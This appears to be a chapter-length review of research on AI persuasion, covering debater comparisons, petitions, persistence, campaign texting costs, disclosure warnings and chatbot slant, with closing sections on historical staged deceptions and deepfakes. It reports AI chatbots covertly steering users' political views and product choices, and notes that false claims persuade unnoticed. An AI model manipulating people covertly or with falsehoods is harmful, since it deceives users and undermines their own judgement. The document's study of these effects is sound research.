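A fairer test of skill has people and AI persuade the same audience in the same format. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), human persuaders and AI models held 18,978 text conversations with members of the British public, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had three weeks to prepare, and competed for prizes of up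 to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in attitude, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could check what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their gain in persuasion, about one point, could be due to chance. No individual persuader was clearly better than the AI.

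The AI wrote replies of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached champion debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its advantage therefore came from writing more in the same time, and people who use AI to persuade others have no reason to slow it down.

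The format may also have favoured the AI. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared passages or type while waiting for a reply, and everyone was talking to a stranger. Humans may do better with an audience that already knows and trusts them, and Dutilh Novaes expects arguments to work with such an audience.

### More facts or better facts

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the unrestricted one made about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people rarely noticed them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

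Other results suggest that the number of claims isn't what matters most. In the first conspiracy experiment, halving the length of the AI's replies cut the number of claims by a third without visibly reducing the effect. Chen and colleagues used the same factual instruction as the *Levers* study and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 did much worse with it, gaining 11.0 percentage points instead of 20.4. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive.

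Chen and colleagues found the largest shifts in conversations where the AI suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. The shifts may have led to the suggestions, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone who is already starting to agree.

These findings can be reconciled if people are persuaded by relevant information that is new to them, since a long list of claims is more likely to contain some. A conspiracy believer may need only the two or three facts that rebut their own reasons for the belief. On a broad issue such as immigration, the AI has no way to predict which facts will matter to the listener, so offering many helps. GPT-5 may already include enough facts without being told to, in which case the instruction would only make it replace other useful material with more facts. No trial has yet varied the number and the relevance of the facts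 separately.

This account is consistent with the theory that people learn from prediction errors. But the information in these conversations was mostly ordinary, such as the fact that a horizontal rod held out the flag on the moon, and nothing dramatic had happened to the participants. This is evidence against the idea that people need a shocking event to change their minds substantially.

### Opinions and actions

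Facts are less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

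The rise of 19.7 percentage points in petition signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations. Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the same experiment, so behaviour changed more than attitudes did. Attitudes shifted most among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already agreed with it.

The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading. The factual instruction from the *Levers* study was among the best at changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points.

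The emotional instruction was to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice. It raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 percentage points. Emotion was slightly more effective than facts at getting people to act, but less effective than a practical plan, and all eight approaches had fairly similar effects.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight approaches in the second. With so few cases, either result is compatible with a moderate true correlation of 0.5. Still, a method's effect on opinions is not a safe guide to whether it will make people act.

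The researchers who compared AI with debaters also tested it against 18 professional fundraisers, from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

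These were small actions, and someone who gives away 21 pence might not give £200. But a short conversation can prompt people to act on views they already hold, so a person who wants signatures or small donations doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

### Larger models and longer conversations

If the ceiling claim is right, persuasion by text will level off at a low limit, however skilled the persuader. AI moved the same audience several points more than champion debaters did, so the debaters had not reached such a limit. *Levers* estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The 15.9-point shift is at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect of a typical article or video in Coppock's experiments.

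The gains from larger models show no plateau, but they are slow. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, another 10 points would take roughly two million times as much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among the leading companies' own models. Better training could raise persuasiveness much faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

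The signs of diminishing returns are stronger within a single conversation. The 200-word messages in the *Levers* study had about two-thirds as much effect as a full conversation, and a single message to conspiracy believers had 79% as much effect as a full one. In the trial with debaters, making about three times as many claims was associated with 4.2 extra points. If the relationship is logarithmic, as the researchers' analysis suggests, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points. An AI that made 74 claims instead of 37 would therefore gain a little, provided that the person kept reading.

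None of these trials tested what happens when someone discusses the same issue with an AI week after week. Broockman and Kalla's CNN experiment suggests that long exposure matters, so this untested case is the most important part of the ceiling claim.

### How long the effects last

Persistence varies a great deal between studies.

| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the shift remaining |
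|---|---|---|
| AI on conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | 2 months | Nearly all |
| AI on college aid for immigrants (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) | 5 weeks | 57% |
| AI on British policy issues (*Levers*) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI on British policy issues (trial with debaters) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders on the same issues (trial with debaters) | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

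In the trial with debaters, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered the later survey. The remaining effect was small, but it had lasted for most of a year after one conversation of about 14 minutes. Its persistence also makes it unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

The reduction in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted because these beliefs are about facts. Someone who has learned why the flag on the moon seemed to wave will seldom come across a new reason to doubt the explanation. Attitudes to immigration, by contrast, depend on how much weight a person gives to different considerations, which each week's news can change. But the effects of factual corrections can also fade, as they did for the correction about Barack Obama's birthplace, and no one has followed the conspiracy believers for as long as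 ten months.

### How many people change sides

The surprise claim is mainly about complete reversals. In the second conspiracy experiment, among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% of those who discussed the theory finished below it, compared with 1.5% of those who discussed something else. So the conversation led about one believer in five to think the theory more likely false than true, which is a large change given that people had rated their belief at about 80 out of 100.

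In the trial with debaters, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it immediately after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. A person could change sides with a small shift, such as from 45 to 55. Most of the average shift disappeared within ten months, so many of these people had presumably changed back.

None of these results amounts to conversion to a new political or religious outlook. The closest is the fall in belief in conspiracy theories that the AI hadn't discussed, which suggests that some people became more sceptical in general. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that participants came to believe false claims less without becoming lastingly better at telling true from false. Converts usually go through months of doubt and gain a new circle of friends, and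 a conversation of less than 15 minutes can't provide either.

### Paid attention

Nearly everyone in these trials was paid to take part. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, long conversations full of information are the most persuasive, but may also be the hardest to get people to have without pay. If 5% of adults had one conversation as effective as those in the trial with debaters, the national average would move by about 0.65 points at first and by about 0.1 points several months later.

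The trials also leave out opposing messages. Outside an experiment, someone who talks with one side's AI may hear from the other side's the next day, and the two effects could cancel out, as they may in televised debates. Friends and party leaders will also give their views.

Participants often didn't know that the AI had instructions to persuade them, and knowing this can make them much harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice before a political conversation with an AI. It explained that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%.

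A similar disclosure made little difference to conspiracy believers, perhaps because strong evidence convinces people even when its source has an obvious aim. Disclosure also made little difference to shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a chatbot steered about 61% of participants to sponsored products. When the researchers labelled those products and told participants about the promotion in advance, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Warnings may work best on contested political questions, where people know there is another side.

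## AI persuasion in everyday use and in campaigns

Volunteers in trials are paid to listen to an AI's arguments, but outside trials people can ignore those arguments or never encounter them. A voter can delete a text message that contains one, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners may never mention politics to it. To judge the effect of AI persuasion outside trials, we need to know how many people listen without being paid and whether they are as easy to persuade as the volunteers.

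### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person first has to *receive* a message, which means noticing it and taking it in, and then has to *accept* it. So

chance of persuading someone = chance they receive the message × chance they accept it once received.

Zaller argued that the chance of receiving a message and the chance of accepting it tend to move in opposite directions. People who follow politics closely receive almost every message, but they know enough to reject the ones that conflict with their views. Suppose such a person has a 90% chance of receiving a message and a 10% chance of then accepting it, which gives a 9% chance of persuasion. Someone who ignores the news might have chances of 10% and 70%, which gives 7%. Someone moderately interested in politics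 might have chances of 50% and 40%, which gives 20%, the highest of the three.

Chen and colleagues criticise research on AI persuasion for measuring only acceptance. When people are paid to talk with a chatbot, nearly all of them receive the message, including those who would normally avoid politics. In Zaller's account, these people accept messages most readily. People who answer a campaign's text without being paid may be more interested in politics and harder to persuade. If so, multiplying a trial's effect by a campaign's reach will overestimate the campaign's effect, even when the estimate of reach is correct.

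### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested both steps together. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction to persuade. The third group used the same version as the second, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

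Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Because the open conversation had such a large effect, it is unlikely that these participants were unusually stubborn or that nobody changes their mind about this policy.

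The hidden effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. Even at the top of the range this margin allows, about 0.12, the hidden effect would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The implications for the ceiling claim depend on how often the policy came up. Suppose it came up with only 9% of participants, and those exchanges were as persuasive as the open conversation. The average effect across all participants would then be 0.09 × 0.36, or about 0.03, which is what Kalla found. In that case, the average was small because the policy rarely came up. If the policy came up with everyone, the hidden arguments had less than a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, and people must have resisted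 or overlooked them.

Both explanations fit the two averages, but lack of exposure probably accounts for much of the gap. People mostly ask chatbots for help with their own tasks, such as writing a cover letter or fixing a boiler, which have little to do with a particular economic policy. Kalla similarly argues that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Some of the gap may also have arisen because a remark slipped into an answer about something else is likely to be shorter than a whole conversation on the subject, and because the effect of a remark from the second week had six more weeks to fade.

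The experiment is therefore better evidence about reach than about the limits of argument. Like the earlier trials, it doesn't show what happens when someone discusses the same political issue with an AI every week. A chatbot that brought up politics unprompted would reach more of its users than Kalla's did, but they might get annoyed and switch to another one.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

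A campaign can buy people's attention instead of waiting for them to mention its issue. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of getting Americans to talk with a persuasive chatbot and estimated what each would cost. They assumed that a conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their survey experiment, where it raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points. On that assumption, about 20 conversations produce one additional supporter.

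| Way of finding people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta, with no payment for chatting | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advert on Meta, offering $1 for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey site (Prolific) | $2.39 | $48 |

The AI itself cost about five cents per conversation, so nearly all the money was spent on getting people to talk to it. For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter with YouTube video ads costs $100.

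That comparison is much less favourable to AI than it looks. The $100 depends on their assumption that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect, and they made no such reduction for the chatbot. With the median expert's figure of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They also used a price of $50 per thousand views from campaign professionals, while Google's own figures ranged from $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, advertisements would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter even with the 1% assumption. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530.

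Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently. They also found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta, which suggests the effect would be smaller among ordinary users. In these estimates, a "persuaded voter" is someone who newly supports a policy. Changing how people vote is much harder, at least late in a general election.

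A shortage of people willing to talk to a chatbot limits a campaign more than the price does. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 new supporters, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters.

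Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues against panic in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that chatbots are persuasive and make persuasion very cheap. His main argument is that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Chen and colleagues' recruitment figures support him on attention. The trials give less support to his point about existing views, since AI moved people who began as opponents more than average.

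### Texts and advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 let campaigns try the technology on voters outside research studies. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (Kathryn Watson, CBS News, 2026) describes how a growing number of campaigns used AI to text voters. A campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to talk to people. The model can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

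One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to restrict new data centres. He decided to use the chatbots anyway, as another way to make voters feel that the campaign was listening to them.

Most voters didn't reply to such messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded at all. If each of those people had a conversation as persuasive as the open one in Kalla's experiment, the average effect across everyone targeted would be

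0.36 × 0.017 ≈ 0.006 standard deviations.

On a yes-or-no question, the same calculation gives 21 × 0.017, or about 0.36 percentage points. A campaign that texted 100,000 people would have 1,700 conversations and gain about 360 supporters for its policy.

This is probably too optimistic, because many of those who replied will have sent only a word or two. Tadepalli reports that between 10% and 20% of them stayed engaged for an hour or more. If they were the only ones persuaded, the average effect would be about 0.001 standard deviations. But an hour is far longer than the conversations in most trials, so the true effect may lie between the two figures. The calculation also leaves out people who were influenced by the first text but didn't reply.

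The method could be cost-effective despite low response rates. At a hypothetical price of three cents per text, 100,000 texts would cost $3,000, or about $8 for each of the 360 supporters. If the real effect were a fifth as large, the cost would be about $42 per supporter, still less than Chen and colleagues estimated for any of their chatbot methods. A campaign might also get more from the conversations by encouraging existing supporters to vote or volunteer, since the petition trials showed that AI can prompt people to act on views they already hold.

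Campaigns spent much more on AI-generated advertisements. According to Tadepalli, they spent at least $187 million on them during the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. AI made the videos cheaper or quicker to produce, but like any other advertisement, they can't answer a viewer's objection or find the fact that bears on their particular doubt. We can therefore learn little from their results about the conversations that worked so well in trials.

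### Looking for AI persuasion in election results

Tadepalli argues that AI's success in trials has not carried over to real politics. If AI gave every campaign and intelligence agency superhuman powers of persuasion, he reasons, we should see the results. Elections, for example, should swing late towards the side that used AI most, and the polls should partly miss the swing. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertisements in 2026, so they should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that campaigns admitted the advertisements weren't very effective, and that covert foreign operations using ChatGPT have attracted almost no audience.

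His explanation is that trials make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Outside a trial, a canvasser first has to get people to listen.

The explanation is plausible, and Kalla's experiment supports the part about attention, but the poll errors are weak evidence for the explanation. Polls can be wrong because one party's supporters are less willing to answer them, or because pollsters misjudge who will vote. The effects of campaigns are also normally too small to detect in an error of four points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the trials by Lin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, puts the effect of political advertising on people's choice of candidate at less than one percentage point. If AI-generated advertisements won the Republicans half a point that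 the polls missed, then without the advertisements the polls would have underestimated Democrats by 4.5 points instead of 4.

If an advertisement persuaded voters in September, polls taken in October already include that change, so comparing polls with results can show only what changed after the last interviews. The parties also differed in many ways besides their use of AI. A party that expects a bad year may be more willing to try something new, so heavy use of AI could coincide with poor results even if the AI helped.

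The election results are evidence against very large effects. If AI-generated advertisements had moved the whole electorate by 10 points, as conversations moved opposing voters in the Canadian and Polish trials, the Republicans would probably have done much better. But with a response rate of 1.7%, even an extremely persuasive chatbot wouldn't visibly change a national result. Tadepalli is right that campaigns haven't yet turned AI's persuasiveness into large swings, though we can't tell from the election whether AI helped them a little. To measure a small effect, a campaign would have to text a randomly chosen half of its list and survey both halves afterwards.

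### What warnings do

People in ordinary life also hear criticism of AI, whereas many trial participants had no particular reason to distrust the chatbot. The notice that Orchinik and Rand showed participants cut persuasion by about half, though it was only a few sentences long and didn't mention the topic. In one of their two studies, some participants were also told which side the AI would take, but this didn't detectably reduce persuasion further. The notice didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, and its effect on persuasion didn't vary detectably between topics or between factual and emotional appeals.

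*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more partisan warning. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to talk each person out of one of these beliefs in three rounds of conversation.

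Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Another group first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. They also saw a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with Donald Trump if they were Democrats or Nancy Pelosi if they were Republicans. In this group, agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief was 22%, compared with 34% without the warning. A milder warning that left out the material about Altman reduced persuasion by 23%.

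People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more in their conversations, which suggests that the warning worked by leading them to dispute what the chatbot said rather than simply ignore it as a biased source. They were also somewhat less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations) and trusted chatbots in general a little less (by 0.10).

In this experiment the AI argued for the consensus among economists, so the warning helped people keep mistaken beliefs, as Gershman's account of auxiliary hypotheses would predict. Politicians in the United States already attack chatbots in this way, and Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke". As more people see chatbots as partisan, trials in which the AI seemed neutral will become a poorer guide to how persuasive it is.

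Warnings may also have less effect in daily life than in these experiments, where participants read them just before a single conversation. Someone who sees the same notice every time they open an app may soon stop reading it.

### When people ask a chatbot how to vote

When a voter asks a chatbot which party has the better housing policy, the chatbot already has their attention. Most of the reasons for thinking that AI persuasion has little reach assume that a campaign or a chatbot first has to win it. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and many more people use them now. In France, Badouard (2026) writes in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* ("AI, tell me who to vote for") that millions of people consult a chatbot every day and that chatbots' influence on political opinion could be an important issue in the coming election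 campaign.

Slanted chatbot answers could matter more than campaign texts. If 10% of voters asked a chatbot for political advice, and its slant moved them as far as Kalla's open conversation did, the reach formula would give an average effect of 0.036 standard deviations across all voters, six times the figure for the texting campaign. Rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, but a slant in one widely used chatbot would push all of its users in the same direction. The slant could be unintended, since a model can pick one up from its training data.

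People may also resist chatbots less than they resist other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to change the mind of something that has no real opinions. This fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that their warning made people argue more and reduced persuasion.

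The effect may not extend to divisive political issues. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for immigrants' access to college aid, it was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or a human. Few people have had to defend their choice of when to exercise, but they have usually heard both sides on immigration and may be ready to defend their view against anyone.

There are other reasons to doubt that slanted advice would sway people as much as a persuasive conversation. A balanced-looking answer with a slight lean is much weaker than nine minutes of deliberate argument, and someone who asks for advice may check it with a friend or a newspaper. Users can also compare chatbots from different companies, and a company's critics could easily publicize an obvious slant. However, people who ask how to vote are more likely than most to be undecided and therefore open to persuasion.

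Kalla's experiment is reassuring about a hidden slant on a single economic policy over eight ordinary weeks. It is less informative about the last week of an election campaign, when many users might bring up politics themselves. To study that directly, researchers would have to randomly vary the slant of a chatbot's answers to people who were already asking it how to vote, which would be hard to justify in a real election.

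## Staged events, from historical deceptions to synthetic media

The main obstacle to AI persuasion outside trials is getting people to listen. A staged event avoids this obstacle because people who never mention politics to a chatbot will still hear about an explosion. The stager still needs people to believe that the event happened and to draw the intended conclusion from it. Soldiers, forgers and governments tried to do this long before computers could help them, and four of their best-known deceptions left enough evidence to judge how well they worked.

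### Two pretexts for invasion

On 18 September 1931, a Japanese lieutenant set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-eastern China. It damaged about a metre and a half of one rail, and a train passed over the spot a few minutes later. The Japanese army in the region blamed Chinese troops, attacked their garrison the next morning and controlled the city by evening. Within five months it had occupied every major town in Manchuria.

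The officers behind the explosion had finished their plans by the end of May. Their most important audience was their own side. The war minister in Tokyo had sent a general to restrain them, and their commander approved the attack only after it had begun. Blaming the Chinese let them present the invasion as self-defence, which made it much harder for a government that might have forbidden it to call the troops back. From October the army also broadcast propaganda to Japan from captured radio stations. There were no opinion polls, so nobody can separate the explosion's effect on the Japanese public from that of the victories and broadcasts that followed.

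The deception did not convince the League of Nations. In October 1932 a commission under the British Earl of Lytton rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, though it did not say who had planted the explosives. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria. Investigators established the officers' role after Japan's defeat in 1945.

Germany used a similar pretext in 1939. On the evening of 31 August, SS men seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a message in Polish to make the attack look Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local farmer with Polish sympathies, whom the secret police had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

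Much of what historians know about the operation comes from an affidavit that its leader, Alfred Naujocks, gave for the Nuremberg trials. In the trial transcript for 20 December 1945, reproduced on the French history website PHDN, Naujocks says that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, gave him his orders on about 10 August. By Naujocks's account, Heydrich wanted proof of Polish attacks to show to the foreign press and to use in German propaganda, and said he expected Germany to attack Poland within a few days.

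So the invasion didn't depend on the broadcast. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would provide a pretext and that it need not be credible. Foreign opinion was sceptical, partly because Germany did not let neutral observers investigate. Britain and France declared war two days after the invasion. German newspapers had been accusing Poland of persecuting ethnic Germans for months, so one more incident can't have surprised many of their readers. The American correspondent William Shirer found people in Berlin apathetic on the day the war began.

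Both deceptions gave men who already commanded troops an excuse to use them. Someone without an army would have gained much less from the same deception.

### The Zinoviev letter

On 25 October 1924, four days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* published the Zinoviev letter, a forgery that appeared to come from Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Communist International in Moscow. It urged British communists to prepare for revolution and suggested that the Labour government's planned treaties with the Soviet Union would help them. The *Mail* sold nearly two million copies a day, and its editor had shared the letter with rival papers, so every newspaper carried the story that morning, according to PoliticsHome.

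The Conservatives won 412 seats, up from 258, while Labour fell from 191 to 151. For years, many Labour supporters blamed the letter for the defeat. But Labour's share of the vote rose by 2.6 percentage points, partly because it ran more candidates. The Conservatives gained 8.8 points and the Liberals lost 11.9. *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, argues that the Conservatives were bound to win anyway because they had reunited after splitting over free trade in 1923. The letter may have frightened some Liberals into voting Conservative, but the Liberal vote was already collapsing. Every newspaper carried the story, so there is no unexposed group of voters to compare with the rest.

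British officials widely accepted the Zinoviev letter as real. After the election a Cabinet committee also concluded that it was genuine, and the new government cancelled the treaty with the Soviet Union. Zinoviev had denied writing the letter two days before the vote, but his full denial did not appear in English until December. In 1967 three journalists published the account of a Russian émigré's widow, who said she had watched the letter being forged. Gill Bennett, the Foreign Office's chief historian, went through the British and Russian archives in the late 1990s and still could not say for certain who wrote it.

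The Spectator Australia's review of Bennett's later book reports her view that the Zinoviev letter mattered partly because it accurately reflected what Moscow wanted. The letter spread easily because it confirmed what many readers already feared about Labour. People readily accept a forgery that fits what they already believe, but it gives them little reason to change their views. A forgery that contradicts their beliefs could in principle change them more, but people are also more likely to doubt it and check.

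### The Kuwaiti incubators

On 10 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl identified only as Nayirah spoke to a group of US Congress members. She said she had volunteered at a Kuwaiti hospital and seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them on the cold floor to die. An estimated 35 to 53 million Americans saw parts of her testimony on television that night. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story at least ten times in the following weeks, and seven senators cited it in speeches supporting the use of force.

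Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992) describes how a group funded almost entirely by the Kuwaiti government hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing. The firm received $5.6 million between August and December 1990. Nayirah later told investigators working for Kuwait that she had stopped at the hospital for only a few minutes and had seen one baby outside an incubator for a moment.

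Several doctors seemed to confirm her story. One, who introduced himself as a surgeon, told the United Nations Security Council that 120 newborn babies had been buried under his supervision. He was in fact an orthodontist, and three days later he told Human Rights Watch's Middle East division that he had direct knowledge of only 40. Nobody had examined the bodies to find out how the babies had died. Two other doctors gave similar accounts, also without first-hand knowledge of the cause of death. Amnesty International nevertheless accepted the story and published a figure of 312 deaths. The witnesses were less independent than they looked, much like the neighbours in the earlier example who all repeat one man's story.

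The testimony does not seem to have greatly changed American opinion, since polls did not move clearly towards war in October or early November. According to Gallup, roughly seven in ten Americans still wanted to wait in both months, and little more than one in five wanted military action. MERIP's *The Media and the Polls* (1993) cites a 20 November poll in which only 21% thought the United States should start military action. Approval of Bush's handling of the crisis had fallen from 59% to about 50% in a month.

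The big change in support for war came later. Moore reports in *Americans Believe U.S. Participation in Gulf War a Decade Ago Worthwhile* that in mid-November 37% favoured going to war if the situation had not changed by January, while 51% were opposed. Two weeks later 53% were in favour and 40% opposed. The 16-point rise in support is about 0.3 standard deviations. Between the two polls, on 29 November, the UN Security Council authorised the use of force. In early January, 62% supported military action when Gallup's question mentioned the UN resolutions and the allies' involvement, and 52% when it didn't. Other countries' approval seems to have mattered more to Americans than the incubator story did.

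The story could still have had an indirect effect. The orthodontist addressed the Security Council two days before it voted, although the United States had been lobbying its members for weeks. The story may also have kept public support from falling further. The political scientist John Mueller studied hundreds of polls and concluded that a growing sense that war was inevitable probably helped Bush most, according to the summary in Middle East Quarterly's *Policy and Opinion in the Gulf War* (1994).

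A few votes in Congress may have been easier to change than national opinion. In January 1991 the Senate authorised the war by 52 votes to 47, so the resolution would have failed if three supporters had switched sides. Seven senators had cited the incubators, but we can't tell whether any of them would have voted differently without the story.

Some journalists had doubts early on. In the Los Angeles Times (1991), the day after the bombing began, a columnist asked whether any hospital in Kuwait was likely to have so many incubators, when a large public hospital in Los Angeles had 13. But Iraq had kept independent investigators out of Kuwait. After its troops left, Human Rights Watch researchers visited the hospitals and read the cemetery records. They found that one cemetery had buried 30 infants in one day in August, more than it usually buried in a month. Nineteen of them had died before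 the invasion, and their bodies had been kept in hospital morgues.

| Deception | Intended result | Time until that result | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukden incident, 1931 | Invasion of Manchuria | Hours | After 1945 |
| Gleiwitz incident, 1939 | Invasion of Poland | Hours | 1945 |
| Zinoviev letter, 1924 | Labour's defeat | 4 days | 1967 and 1999 |
| Nayirah testimony, 1990 | War against Iraq | 14 weeks | 1991 and 1992 |

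In all four cases, exposure came too late to change the outcome, but there is no good evidence that the deception itself changed many people's minds in any of them. These cases are famous because wars or elections followed them, and people soon forget fakes that fail. A completely successful deception would also be missing from the record, since nobody would know it was a deception.

### Experiments with synthetic video

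Experiments can provide the comparison group that historical cases lack. A *deepfake* is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI to show something that never happened. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested deepfakes on more than 5,700 Americans. In a simulated news feed, some participants saw a fake video of a scandal involving Senator Elizabeth Warren, while others heard fake audio of it or read about it in text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the audio and text were about as convincing. The video also did not make people feel worse about Warren than the other formats did.

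The result from Barari and colleagues seems to conflict with the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which video made people more likely to believe events had happened. But Wittenberg and colleagues compared a clip with its transcript, whereas Barari and colleagues compared a clip with an ordinary false news report. People may distrust a transcript more than a headline, because they expect a newspaper to have checked its headlines.

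Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a deepfake in which a Christian Democrat leader appeared to joke about the crucifixion. These participants rated him lower than the control group did, but their view of his party did not change. Showing the clip to people it was likely to offend strengthened the effect only in a small subgroup. Such subgroup results can be unreliable, as the backfire effect shows.

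People now have little chance of spotting a good fake by eye. In a 2024 CSIS study, nearly 1,300 North Americans told real from synthetic media 51.2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy was 49% for images and 55% for video with sound. If people are equally accurate on real and fake clips, a viewer's judgement that a clip is real raises the odds that it is real by a factor of only 1.05 (0.512/0.488). Generators have improved since then. Viewers therefore have to rely on who published a clip and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

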